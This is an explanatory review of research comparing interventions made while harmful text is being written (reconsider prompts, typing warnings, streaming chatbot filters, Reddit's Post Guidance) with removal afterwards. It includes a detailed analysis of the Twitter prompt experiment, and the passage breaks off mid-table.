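# Stopping harmful text while it is being written, compared with removing it afterwards

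## At what points can harmful text be stopped?

Content moderation means deciding which texts, images and videos an online service will carry, and acting on those decisions. It developed to deal with things people post, such as insults, threats, spam and hate speech. Companies that run chatbots now do something similar with text that a language model writes at a user's request.

In both settings, the operator has to choose whether to act before or after other people can see the text. Advice, warnings, blocks and cut-offs that come before that point all count here as intervention during writing. Taking down or withdrawing text after that point is removal afterwards. The timing determines who has read the text by the time the operator acts. It also limits the remedies, since advice on wording is little use once a comment has been posted.

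### One rude comment

A platform can advise someone who is still typing a comment, before anyone else has seen it. *Before the Outrage* (2025), a survey of research on predicting antisocial behaviour online, gives the example of software that suggests milder phrasing for a contentious comment. *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (Su, Zierau and colleagues, 2025) tested a less direct approach, a dashboard that showed people the emotional tone of their own draft, or of other people's comments, before they posted. Hate speech fell in a simulated discussion of abortion with 103 participants, but the effects were modest. The dashboards may also have had a side effect, because participants expressed more anger, fear and sadness. Another drawback of advising people this early is that a program must read drafts they may never post.

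When a writer presses send, the platform can show a reconsider prompt, a message that asks the writer to review the text but allows sending it anyway. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, tested a prompt on Twitter that appeared when a user clicked "Reply" and let the user edit, delete or post the reply as written. Other users could not see the reply while the prompt was open. A platform can also block the text outright at this point.

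Some communities hide each post after it is sent until a person or program approves it. Facebook Groups administrators can turn this on for their own group, and a post may then wait hours or even days (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022, *Post Approvals in Online Communities*). Several language editions of Wikipedia use a variant called FlaggedRevs, in which readers still see the last approved version of an article while an edit from a new or anonymous contributor waits for review (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022, *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*).

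Holding text for human review before publication hides an insult from its target, but moderators still have to read the same material as they would after publication. Su and colleagues list moderators' distress among the drawbacks of acting after publication.

Once the reply is public, the woman and everyone else who follows the thread can read it, and the platform can act only after a person or program notices it. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes how this usually works: users report posts, programs detect likely violations and sometimes act on them without a person, and contracted moderators review hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each decision. A moderator can then delete the reply or hide it from the person it was aimed at. Removal prevents further views, but it doesn't undo earlier ones or get rid of screenshots and angry answers. How much harm it prevents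 therefore depends on how quickly it happens and how many people read the reply before then. A count of removed posts doesn't measure this, because it treats a deletion after two views the same as one after twenty thousand.

### Before and after publication

Researchers usually group the points at which harmful text can be stopped into those before publication and those after it, often citing *The Virtues of Moderation* by the legal scholar James Grimmelmann (2015). The paper distinguishes moderation *ex ante* (before the fact) from moderation *ex post* (after it). Moderators who act beforehand use their control of the infrastructure to allow some actions and prohibit others, while those who act afterwards punish offenders and repair what has gone wrong.

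According to Grimmelmann, moderating content before it is posted can produce consistency, because the same rules apply to everything, but readers have to wait. Moderating it afterwards saves effort, since moderators look only where they need to, but bad content stays up for a while. Grimmelmann considered this dangerous where a community is trying to teach its members how to behave. The two approaches also reinforce each other. For example, when people are repeatedly glared at for sending personal remarks by reply-all, members learn to check themselves before sending.

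Tran and colleagues use the plainer terms prepublication and postpublication moderation for the same distinction, and add that most systems that moderate before publication also do some moderation afterwards. So the practical question is mostly what an early step adds to a service that will still remove content after publication.

The distinction is less clear on its early side. Katsaros and colleagues class their prompt as *ex ante* moderation, which matches its timing, but the prompt prohibits nothing, so it fits poorly with the idea of allowing some actions and forbidding others. The word "proactive" is also unclear. Su and colleagues use it both for reminders that writers see before posting and for filtering by moderators afterwards. A study of "proactive moderation" might therefore concern a gentle message or a queue that delays posts for days, and there is no reason to expect the two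 to have similar effects.

### One chatbot answer

A chatbot's answer may have no single moment of publication. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and many services stream the answer, displaying tokens as the model produces them. The user can therefore see the start of an answer before the model has produced the end.

Suppose a user asks how to make a poisonous gas at home. Software can check the request before the model generates anything, and if it blocks the request, the model doesn't write an answer. Microsoft's Foundry service offers this check and another on the model's output. For agents, which are models that act by calling other programs (tools), it can also check what the agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns. The operator can have the system block what it detects or only annotate it, which means labeling the text and letting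 it through.

If the request passes, generation begins. A whole-answer filter judges the answer once it is complete. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Judgment to Interference* that the service must then either show the text as it is generated and withdraw harmful answers after the user has seen them, or hold back every answer until it has been checked, which makes every user wait. A streaming filter judges the answer repeatedly during generation and can cut it off partway.

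What the user sees depends on whether the system checks text before or after displaying it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In the default mode, the system buffers the answer and scans each chunk before passing it on, which adds some delay. In the other mode, chunks go straight to the user while the scan runs in the background, and the system blocks only the chunks that come after the scan finds something. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes a similar pair of modes. In the faster one, the warning arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, or around 170 English words. Microsoft recommends that applications using this mode take further measures, such as redacting text already on the screen.

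A classifier can stop an answer partway through. In the example in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the application then receives the unfinished answer and a marker showing that a classifier intervened and which category of rule was at issue. The application must remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the history, before the conversation can usefully continue. It can also send the request to a different model.

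When a chatbot's answer is withdrawn, usually only one person has read it, while thousands may have read the rude reply before it was removed. That doesn't mean less is at stake. Unlike the woman insulted on the cycle-lane thread, the chatbot user asked for the text and can copy the instructions in a second. One reader may be enough for such instructions to cause harm, so withdrawing them is almost useless. Withdrawal makes more sense when the user asked for something harmless and the model produced something vile, which Li and colleagues note can also happen.

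### Changing a mind and cutting off a model

A reconsider prompt and a streaming filter both act early, but they work differently, so evidence about one should not be treated as evidence about the other. The prompt works by changing a person's choice. Katsaros and colleagues designed theirs for people writing in a "hot" emotional state, on the theory that a pause would let some of them cool down. Its success depends on who is writing, how angry they are and whether they think the insult was deserved. It might also affect the person's next comment, because people remember being asked to reconsider.

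A streaming filter is a separate program that scores the text as it is written and stops it when the score is too high. It doesn't change the model, which is as likely as before to begin the same answer if it gets the same request tomorrow. Developers can use a filter's verdicts to retrain a model. Li and colleagues did so, and the retrained model scored higher for harmlessness than one trained by a standard method, but the cut-off alone would not have produced that improvement. The platform evidence may still apply to the chatbot's user, who is a person, sees the answer stop, and decides whether to rephrase the request or drop it.

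The filter is also separate from the model's own training to refuse. Developers train most chatbots to decline harmful requests, for example by having people rate answers and adjusting the model towards the ones they prefer. This training changes what the model writes, while the filter inspects the result, including any harmful text the training failed to prevent. A user who reads "I can't help with that" may not know which of the two was responsible, but Anthropic reports them to developers differently: the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text, a classifier's cut-off carries its own marker, and a request that fails an input check produces an error code. A test that counts only the harmful answers reaching users measures all of these safeguards together, so researchers have to run the same model with the filter switched off to learn what the filter contributes.

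### Measuring a classifier's mistakes

Most of these steps rely on a classifier, a program that scores how likely a text is to break a rule. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system acts on any text that scores above it. The system can err by treating harmless text as harmful (a false positive) or by letting harmful text through (a miss). Grimmelmann mentions one kind of false positive, the "Scunthorpe problem", named after an English town whose name contains an obscenity that crude word filters catch.

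Take 100 invented posts, of which 10 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 8 | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| Harmless posts | 4 (false positives) | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, 4 of 90, or 4.4%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and comes to 0.73, which papers often print as 73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier that flagged all 100 posts would have perfect recall and a precision of 10%, but an F1 of only 0.18.

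Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more harmful posts, and lowering it does the opposite. At a higher threshold, the same classifier might flag six posts, five of them harmful, which raises precision to 83% and lowers recall to 50%.

Precision also depends on how common harmful posts are, which is easy to forget when comparing studies. Suppose the classifier in the table reads 1,000 posts and, as before, only 10 of them are harmful. At the same error rates, it flags 8 harmful posts and 44 harmless ones. Recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but precision falls to 15%.

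Published figures are often incomplete. Before the Twitter experiment, Katsaros and colleagues had annotators judge 1,929 replies that met the conditions for a prompt, and the majority verdict was "toxic" for 95% of them, which is a high precision. But the annotators saw no replies from below the threshold, so the result doesn't measure how many offensive replies went out without a prompt.

### What a fair comparison would need

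An experiment could test the effect of timing by randomly assigning writers whose texts were flagged by the same classifier at the same threshold. The platform would act before publication for half the writers and remove the text afterwards for the other half. Researchers would then count how many people read harmful text from each group and measure how much harmless text each group lost.

If the two timings are tested on different texts, the result may only show that spam is easier to deal with than insults. If they use different classifiers, the timing with the better classifier will look better. Random assignment matters most, because the reasons communities choose their moderation settings can also affect the results. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared 8,767 Facebook Groups that switched on post approvals with 224,635 that changed no moderation settings. The groups that switched had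 been growing faster, and their reports and deletions had jumped just before the change. Groups often calm down after such a jump whatever their administrators do. The researchers paired each group that switched with a similar one that had not, which helps with the differences they could measure but not with the others.

Most studies cannot show whether stopping harmful text while it is being written works better than removing it afterwards. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), which presents a dataset of moderation actions, notes that studies of their effects typically compare behaviour before and after an intervention, using descriptive or quasi-causal designs. Katsaros and colleagues randomly assigned users to receive a prompt or no prompt, so their study can show what a prompt adds but not whether it works better than removal.

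Comparing the two methods on the same texts is also hard with human writers, because a prompt that works changes the text. The comparison has to start from what people tried to post. On Twitter, for example, users entered the experiment when they first wrote a reply that qualified for the prompt. The comparison is much easier with chatbots, because researchers can record a set of answers and run a streaming filter and a whole-answer filter on exactly the same words. But the recording doesn't show how users would respond in a live conversation, where they would see the answer stop and might ask again.

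## Does asking people to reconsider reduce offensive posts?

Asking people to reconsider reduces offensive posts slightly. In the Twitter experiment, the most informative field test of a reconsider prompt, users who could receive the prompt sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than users who could not. They also edited or cancelled 31% of the replies that triggered it. Companies usually publish the second kind of figure about their own prompts, which can make the effect seem much larger than the overall reduction in offensive replies.

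### The Twitter experiment

Katsaros and colleagues ran the experiment for six weeks, from 26 February to 8 April 2021, on 219,052 users. Only English replies to another person's tweet qualified for the prompt, and only if they reached a set score on a classifier. The classifier, which Twitter had trained on tweets labeled by people, was designed to detect content such as threats, sexual harassment and attacks on individuals. Nobody received more than two prompts in a day.

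The experiment randomly assigned each user to the prompt group or the control group when they wrote their first qualifying reply, and kept them there for the rest of the six weeks. Since everyone had written at least one qualifying reply, the results describe people who are offensive at least occasionally, rather than Twitter users as a whole.

Users in the control group sent an average of 6.20 offensive replies, and users in the prompt group sent 5.80. If the prompt had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about once in ten million experiments. Total replies averaged 199 per user in the control group and 201 in the prompt group, a difference that chance could easily explain, so there is no sign that the prompt made people reply less overall.

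Annotators had judged 95% of qualifying replies toxic, so few users received a prompt for something harmless. That makes the experiment cleaner, but it also means Katsaros and colleagues hardly tested how people react when they are prompted by mistake. A platform with a worse classifier can't assume it would get the same results.

All three authors worked for Twitter when they did the research, which Twitter funded. The classifier was internal to the company, so it is hard for outsiders to check what it counted as offensive. In the paper's favour, it reports a failed prediction and considerable evidence that people edited their insults without improving them.

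### What people did with the prompt

Users sent 69% of prompted replies exactly as they had written them. They cancelled 9% and revised 22%.

All three researchers independently labeled the drafts and final versions of 100 revised replies from the first week. They judged 37% of the revisions milder than the draft, usually because the user had removed a swear word or an insult, 60% just as offensive, and 3% worse because the user had added an attack. The 60% included 23% in which the user had changed nothing of substance, 18% in which they had disguised a swear word with asterisks or similar tricks, 9% in which they had abbreviated one, and 9% in which they had replaced one attack with another.

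A milder reply can still be offensive, so the researchers also had outside annotators judge the final versions of 1,113 revised replies. The annotators found 34% inoffensive. They didn't see the drafts, a few of which may already have been inoffensive, since annotators had earlier disagreed with the classifier about 5% of the time.

Users revised about 7% of all prompted replies into inoffensive ones (34% of 22%) and cancelled another 9%. Together these make 16%, so by this estimate roughly one prompt in six stopped an offensive reply.

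### From one in six to 6.4%

Users in the prompt group wrote 1.94 qualifying replies each, on average, against 2.06 in the control group. From these figures we can estimate how many offensive replies the prompt should have prevented per user:

| Source of the reduction | Calculation | Replies per user |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled or made inoffensive | 16% of 1.94 | 0.31 |
| Never written in the first place | 2.06 − 1.94 | 0.12 |
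| Expected total | | 0.43 |
| Observed fall in offensive replies sent | 6.20 − 5.80 | 0.40 |

The two totals are close, which is reassuring because the expected total depends partly on annotators' judgements, while the observed total is the classifier's count of everything users sent.

The 6.4% fall looks small because it is measured against all offensive replies, about two-thirds of which could not have triggered a prompt. Control users sent 6.20 offensive replies each but wrote only 2.06 that qualified for one. The cap of two prompts a day probably explains much of this difference, since someone in a long quarrel can send ten offensive replies in an evening, although the paper doesn't break the difference down. Measured against the qualifying replies alone, the fall of 0.40 replies per user is about 19%. A platform with a higher cap might therefore prevent more than 6.4% of offensive replies,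 provided people kept paying attention to the prompts.

The same classifier triggered the prompts and counted the results, so an insult disguised with asterisks would count as a success if the classifier missed it. Disguises and abbreviations together made up 27% of revisions, or about 0.12 replies per user. Even if the classifier had missed all of them, they would account for less than a third of the fall.

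### Repeat offences and replies from other people

The 0.12 replies that users never wrote are the more interesting part of the reduction, because they suggest that the prompt affected what people did next. The gap between the groups widened with each further qualifying reply:

| Qualifying reply | Control users who wrote one | Prompt-group users who wrote one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 109,446 | 109,394 | 0.0% |
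| Second | 41,532 | 39,731 | −4.3% |
| Third | 21,979 | 20,164 | −8.3% |
| Fourth | 13,885 | 12,294 | −11.5% |
| Fifth | 9,450 | 8,232 | −12.9% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Katsaros and colleagues state that 20% fewer users in the prompt group made five or more qualifying replies. This conflicts with the table, which shows that 12.9% fewer users made a fifth reply, because everyone who made five or more also made a fifth. Most likely, the 20% refers to replies instead of users. Subtracting the first four rows from each group's total leaves 39,253 fifth-or-later replies in the control group and 31,265 in the prompt group, which is 20% fewer. If so, fewer users in the prompt group made a fifth offensive reply, and those who did wrote fewer after it, on average.

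Katsaros and colleagues suggest that prompts may make people more careful about what they post later. Another possibility is that cancelling an insult ends the argument, so the person has no occasion to write another insult. The experiment can't separate this effect from a lasting change in habits. It also didn't follow users after the prompts stopped, which would have been the best way to find out.

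The researchers also looked at how users outside the experiment replied to the prompted tweets. Of these replies, 2.9% were offensive in the prompt group and 3.1% in the control group. That is a relative fall of 5.8%, but only about two fewer offensive replies per thousand. This is weaker evidence than the main result because cancelled tweets received no replies. The comparison is therefore between everything the control group sent and only the tweets that the prompt group still chose to send.

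The researchers predicted that prompting people in heated moments would leave them with less to regret, so they would later delete fewer tweets. This was the prediction that failed, as users in both groups deleted about 18 tweets each. I don't think this is much evidence against the theory, because the experiment could hardly have detected such an effect. Users cancelled only about 0.17 replies each, and the statistical uncertainty in the difference between the groups' deletions was more than twice that.

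### The effect of each further prompt

People responded most to the first prompt, cancelling 11% of their replies. With each further prompt, they became more likely to send the reply unchanged.

Users who received only one prompt in the six weeks and users who received five or more both cancelled 11% of their replies at the first prompt. Within each group of users who received more than one prompt, the share of replies sent unchanged then rose from one prompt to the next. The data therefore don't support the explanation that later prompts go mostly to habitual offenders, who ignore them. Even people who are often offensive will reconsider when the message is new to them, but they later learn to click past it.

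Some of this decline may be less discouraging than it looks because, as Katsaros and colleagues point out, users who have seen a prompt may start reconsidering before they press "Reply". The replies that still trigger a prompt would then be the ones they mean to send. The falling number of repeat offences fits this explanation, but it also fits a mixture of learning and boredom. The researchers recommend changing the prompt's wording and design over time to keep people's attention, but they tested only one version, so they couldn't measure whether this works.

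It is hard to tell from the experiment what a permanent prompt would achieve, because 63% of users wrote only one qualifying reply and had no chance to get tired of the message. After two years, many more of them would have seen it often.

### Prompts on other platforms

Instagram, Nextdoor, YouTube, Wikipedia, Pinterest and TikTok had adopted similar approaches by the time of the Twitter paper, but Katsaros and colleagues noted that none of these platforms had published detailed findings on the effects.

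The closest thing to a second controlled field test is a trial by OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for publishers. Simon's *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions* describes the trial, which began in May 2020 on sites including AOL, Salon and Newsweek, with over 50,000 users and 400,000 comments. OpenWeb scored comments with its own software and with Perspective, a toxic-language classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. If the system would otherwise have rejected a comment or sent it for human review, the user received a message suggesting another look. They could edit the comment once or post it anyway and accept the outcome. A control group received no message.

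OpenWeb's sites could still reject a comment that a user left unchanged, whereas Twitter posted the reply of anyone who ignored the prompt. That probably helps to explain why OpenWeb's users posted only 36% of prompted comments unchanged. In another 18% of cases, users tried to get round the prompt by reposting the comment, for example after refreshing the page.

The share of comments that moderation approved was 2% to 4% higher among users who could receive the message. This is a less demanding measure than Twitter's count of offensive replies. The control group was judged on its first drafts, while the other group got a second try, so some improvement in the approval rate was almost guaranteed. Of the users who edited their comments, 54% wrote a version that the system no longer rejected automatically, but that figure includes comments it then sent to a human moderator. Simon also reports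 a 12.5% rise in civil comments without showing how it follows from the other figures. OpenWeb had a commercial interest in the results because it was selling the feature to publishers.

Some of the published edits were as half-hearted as those on Twitter. One user put spaces between the letters of an insult, and another replaced the whole comment with a rude complaint about OpenWeb's censorship.

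*Quality on the Open Web is on the Rise Thanks to “Nudges”*, a follow-up by Lang, covers 1.9 million prompted comments on 41 publishers' sites in January 2021, without a control group. On the sites from the first trial, the share of users who ignored the message or reposted their comment had fallen since May 2020, the opposite of what happened on Twitter. But Katsaros and colleagues followed the same people from one prompt to the next, while OpenWeb tracked everyone commenting on a site, so the share may have fallen because users who resented the messages left. OpenWeb had also adjusted the wording in response to users' behaviour during the first trial, so its result may support the advice to keep changing the prompt.

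In August 2021, Instagram began showing its stronger warning the first time someone tried to post an offensive comment, rather than only after repeated attempts (Meta, *Protecting Our Community from Abuse on Instagram*, 2021). The warning reminded users of the rules and told them that Instagram might remove or hide the comment. In a company statement carried by Inquirer Technology's *Instagram boosting its protection tools and getting tougher in its warnings*, Instagram said it had shown about a million warnings a day over one week, and that users edited or deleted the comment about half the time. In 2022, it extended the prompts to people replying to an offensive comment (Meta, *Updates to How We Protect People on Instagram From Abuse*, 2022).

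Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, later introduced a broader warning after a case before its Oversight Board, the body that reviews its moderation decisions. Meta had removed a comment from a discussion of protests in Russia because it called someone a "cowardly bot". The Board overturned the removal and recommended telling users when a single phrase was the problem, so that they could repost without it. Meta's *Notifying Users Before Posting Potential Violations* (2025) reports that the resulting warning appeared on more than 100 million pieces of content over 12 weeks in 2023. More than 17 million of these warnings concerned bullying and harassment.

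Twitter also published figures for its prompt in different countries. Together the results look like this:

| Prompt | What users did | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter experiment, 2021 (Katsaros and colleagues) | 69% sent unchanged, 22% revised, 9% cancelled | Yes: 6.4% fewer offensive replies |
| Twitter, English speakers in the US (Twitter) | Over 30% changed or deleted | None given |
| Twitter, Portuguese speakers in Brazil (Twitter) | About 47% changed or deleted | None given |
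| OpenWeb, 2020 (Simon) | 36% posted unchanged, 18% reposted, 34% edited, 12% left | Yes: approval rate 2–4% higher |
| OpenWeb, January 2021 (Lang) | 30% posted unchanged, 16% reposted, 33% edited, 21% left | None reported |
| Instagram, August 2021 (Inquirer Technology) | About 50% edited or deleted | None mentioned |
| Meta, 2023 (Meta) | Over 20% deleted; over 25% for bullying and harassment | None mentioned |

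The Instagram figure doesn't show that offensive comments fell by half. On Twitter, 31% of prompts led to an edit or a cancellation, but only about half of those changes removed the offence, and many offensive replies never triggered a prompt. If a company counts every edit as a success, it includes edits that only added asterisks. Meta's deletions are also ambiguous. The feature invited users to delete a post and publish a corrected version, and the published figure doesn't separate users who did so from those who gave up or posted the insult again.

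The differences between rows are equally hard to interpret. Brazilian users may be more willing to reconsider than Americans, or the Portuguese classifier may have flagged milder replies that people were more willing to change. Instagram's threat of removal may have worked better than Twitter's polite question. In the figures above, no company varied one of these factors while holding the others constant.

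### Reminders that everyone sees

A platform can also remind people of the rules before they write anything, which needs no classifier. *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms in 2,190 Online Science Discussions* (Matias, 2019) reports a trial of this on r/science, a Reddit community with 13 million subscribers. From 25 August to 23 September 2016, randomly chosen discussions carried a notice at the top, and the others served as controls. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the notice warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice, and mentioned that the community had 1,200 moderators.

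Without the notice, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules. The notice raised that by 8.4 percentage points, to about 61%. It also increased newcomers' participation by 70% on average, which Matias attributes partly to a change in who chose to join.

A smaller share of newcomers broke the rules when they saw the notice, but more newcomers commented, so moderators may have had more of their comments to remove. Suppose that 100 newcomers comment without the notice and 170 with it. At the rates above, about 48 of the 100 would break the rules, compared with about 66 of the 170. This is only a rough calculation, and many of the violations would have been jokes. With the Twitter prompt, total replies stayed about the same, so a lower rate of offensive replies also meant fewer of them.

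General appeals to behave well have been less effective. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people a simulated social media feed. Those in the treatment groups saw a message when they entered. The seven messages tested included appeals to social norms, empathy and the reader's reputation, and one meant to calm negative emotions. None significantly changed how much participants engaged with harmful content. The study measured behaviour, but in a feed where nothing real was at stake.

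Unlike these messages, the r/science notice listed specific things that moderators would remove and appeared above the discussion people were about to join. Newcomers also had good reason to believe it. A reconsider prompt is even more specific, because it responds to something the user has just written. That could explain why Twitter's prompt worked and the seven messages didn't, but this is a guess, because the two studies also measured different outcomes.

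### Which prompts still run in 2026?

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective, the classifier behind the OpenWeb trial, will stop working after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Prompts that depend on Perspective will also stop working unless their operators replace it. For example, a plugin for the forum software Discourse asks people whether they are sure before they submit a post that Perspective scores as toxic. In a support thread about the plugin, Discourse points to a newer tool based on general-purpose AI models. Its customers already use this tool and can adapt it to each community's standards.

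A forum that replaces its classifier with a language model will send prompts to different people, so the old response rates may no longer hold. Katsaros and colleagues warned that their results depended on how replies were chosen for prompts, and the same applies to OpenWeb's results. Researchers face a similar problem, because many have used Perspective scores to measure toxicity. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from Perspective's closure for measuring toxicity.

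Current practice at the largest platforms is less clear. Meta updated its account of the Oversight Board feature in February 2025, but the figures date from 2023. Twitter has since become X, and its 2022 announcements don't show what users there see now. The launch announcements from Nextdoor and TikTok don't show what their users see now either.

### Advice during typing

A prompt that appears when someone tries to send an insult comes after they have finished writing it. One participant in a study of a phone keyboard said this might be too late because by then "you've already committed to it".

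Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024), in *Key to Kindness*, built a keyboard to compare warnings during typing with warnings on sending. In their study, 575 adults in the UK answered provocative messages in imitations of WhatsApp and Twitter. Perspective scored what they wrote, and a score of 60% or more triggered a warning. Some versions only showed a message, while others also locked the keyboard or the send button for 30 seconds. A control group used the keyboard without warnings.

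Only 165 participants wrote anything that reached the threshold, so the results rest on 203 flagged messages in the groups that received warnings and 22 in the control group. Of the 203, 62% ended up below the threshold. Toxicity scores fell by an average of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, while in the control group the change was 0.04 and not statistically significant. The study measured behaviour, but the messages were addressed to an invented relative and nobody was going to read them, so participants had little to lose by softening an insult.

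When a warning left people free to continue, their messages ended up 0.15 less toxic if it appeared during typing than if it appeared on sending. Locking the send button for 30 seconds removed this difference, but participants found the delays annoying. A warning during typing also made it clearer which words had triggered it.

However, the program scored unfinished messages during typing, and finishing a sentence can change its score even if the writer ignores the warning. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that a fragment may look toxic when the whole message would not. They also report that people were more likely to revise a message when the warning appeared on sending, which is hard to reconcile with toxicity falling more when simple warnings appeared during typing. I would not rely much on the advantage of early warnings until someone repeats the comparison with messages that people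 actually send.

In follow-up interviews with 17 participants, one objection was that some people type out a furious message to let off steam and then delete it, and a keyboard that interrupts them takes away that outlet. Some participants were uneasy that software might record words they never meant to send. Others worried that if an angry friend suddenly turned polite, they wouldn't know whether the friend felt that way or the keyboard had prompted the change.

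A more elaborate tool warned people about the conversation as well as their own words. In *Thread With Caution*, Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022) tested ConvoWizard, a browser extension for ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for good-faith debate. When a user clicked "reply", the extension estimated the chance that the next comment would be uncivil and showed a warning if that chance exceeded 55%. While the user typed, it checked the draft every five seconds and indicated whether posting it would raise or lower the tension.

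In the first phase, 47 volunteers used the tool for a month and then answered a survey. 77% found the feedback on their drafts at least somewhat useful, and 54% believed it had stopped them from posting something they would have regretted. But these are opinions from people who had volunteered for a study of incivility. 62% also said false alarms were a common problem, and one complained that the tool seemed to flag danger everywhere.

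The second phase measured behaviour by switching the extension's warnings on or off at random for each ChangeMyView post a participant replied to. Only 14 people finished this phase, and the researchers analysed 334 matched pairs of replies. In tense conversations, people spent 9% longer on a reply when they could see the warnings (189.5 seconds against 174.2). Chang and colleagues attribute this to the warnings, because they found no significant increase in calm conversations, where no warning about the conversation appeared. But drafting time rose there too, by about 7% (from 124.3 to 133.4 seconds). With so few participants, the difference between a significant 9% increase and a non-significant 7% increase is weak evidence for their interpretation.

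The tool's estimate of risk also tended to fall slightly as people wrote with warnings on and to rise slightly with them off, but the correlations with drafting time were tiny (−0.06 and 0.05). Participants could see the estimate, which makes it harder to use it to judge success. One described rewording a reply until it stopped showing up orange. Such rewording might make a reply kinder, or it might only lower the score. Lower risk scores also don't prove that the conversations stayed civil.

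Su and colleagues recruited 161 people for their emotion-dashboard experiment but excluded 58, mainly for failing checks such as recalling what feedback they had received. Removing people after random assignment can make groups less comparable, especially when they are as small as the ones that remained: 39 people who received no feedback, 28 who saw an analysis of the other person's emotions and 36 who saw an analysis of their own. A classifier found less hate speech in the group that saw the other person's emotions. Women accounted for the reduction, while men's comments scored slightly higher than in the control group. The increases in anger, fear and sadness among people who saw the other person's emotions were not statistically significant.

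People took feedback about their own emotions less well. Seven of the 36 called it inaccurate, and some felt censored. One participant had mentioned rape as a situation in which abortion was necessary, and found that deleting the word lowered the "fear" score. The score reflected the subject of the comment rather than the writer's feelings. Such feedback may teach people to avoid a subject rather than discuss it more civilly.

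Several participants wanted more specific help. A ConvoWizard user complained about having to rethink a whole statement without learning why one version scored better, and a dashboard user wanted it to underline the words that had caused the result. Software that suggests a milder sentence would address the first complaint. The dashboard came closest by recommending ways to make a comment more neutral, but Su and colleagues always showed these recommendations alongside the emotion scores, so their experiment can't show the effect of the recommendations alone. The keyboard and ConvoWizard left the rewriting to the user. Their results can't be assumed to apply to AI-written suggestions, because accepting a ready-made sentence takes less effort than composing one and may involve less thought about why the first version was hurtful.

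## What happens when a post is checked against rules before it appears?

When a platform checks posts against rules before they appear, people submit fewer posts. Whether a larger number of acceptable posts stay up depends on the rule and on how strictly the platform would have enforced it afterwards. In a randomised trial on Reddit, users whose drafts were checked submitted 13.0% fewer posts but had 5.8% more posts stay up. A similar check on Wikipedia lowered the share of edits that other people undid, but it also lowered the number of edits that survived.

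Unlike the Twitter prompt, which responded to offensive language, the checks in this section enforce whatever rules a community has chosen. Many of those rules concern format or topic, so the results are only partly about harmful text.

### How Post Guidance works

Reddit has more than 100,000 communities, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. r/AskReddit, for example, requires every title to end with a question mark. Moderators have long enforced rules like this with AutoModerator, a program that removes or flags submitted posts based on their text or details of the author's account. Moderators often have to review what it removed and answer authors' complaints.

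Post Guidance applies the same kind of rule while the user is still writing. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2025) describe each rule as a condition the software looks for, a trigger that determines when it looks, and an intervention it carries out if the condition is met. In the version they tested, moderators listed words or text patterns that a post had to contain or avoid. The software checked the draft after every change to the title or body, and could show a message, block the post or do both.

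Suppose someone types "What's the best soup" as a title on r/AskReddit. The title doesn't end with a question mark, so the software shows the moderators' message and blocks the post until the user adds the question mark. AutoModerator would let the user submit the post and then remove it, often without the user noticing.

Blocking suits a requirement this clear, but moderators can choose a warning for vaguer rules. One community that bans requests for tech support checks titles for any of more than 50 words and phrases, including "help", "issue", "account" and "how to". A post called "How to enjoy this game without an account" would trigger the rule, but this false positive would delay the author by only a few seconds because the rule just shows a message.

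Other published examples set minimum and maximum lengths, ban links in titles, or welcome newcomers. None of them targets insults or threats, and a rule such as "be kind" is hard to turn into a list of words.

### The Reddit trial

The trial ran in 33 communities from 24 July to 25 September 2023. When a user first opened the page for writing a post in one of these communities, the researchers randomly gave or denied them Post Guidance, then followed them for 28 days. AutoModerator and human moderators kept removing posts from both groups, so the trial measured the effect of adding early checks to later removal. This makes it the nearest thing to a direct test of the two approaches.

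| | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Submitted posts later removed | 30,232 | 21,995 |
| Posts left standing | 23,268 | 24,527 |
| Left standing per 100 started | 27 | 30 |

In the control group, 56.5% of submitted posts were removed, compared with 47.3% in the group with Post Guidance. The Post Guidance group had 8,237 fewer removed posts, because its users submitted 6,978 fewer posts and 1,259 more of their posts stayed up. So the feature kept users from submitting many posts that would have been removed, and helped a smaller number stay up. These are net figures, though, and some users may have abandoned good posts while others fixed bad ones.

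The fall in submissions probably overstates how many people gave up. A user whose post AutoModerator has removed may fix it and submit it again, which counts as two submissions, while a user with Post Guidance can fix the draft first and submit it once. The 5.7% fall in posts started probably overstates it for the same reason.

The accepted version of the paper has some inconsistencies. Its abstract counts a post as left standing if it survived for 72 hours, while its list of variables gives 24 hours. The caption of one figure describes a fall in surviving posts, although the text and the counts show a rise. The counts also give an increase of about 5.4%, slightly less than the reported 5.8%. None of this reverses the result, and the statistical uncertainty is much larger than the discrepancy between the two percentages, as the 95% confidence intervals show:

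| Outcome per user | Change with Post Guidance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
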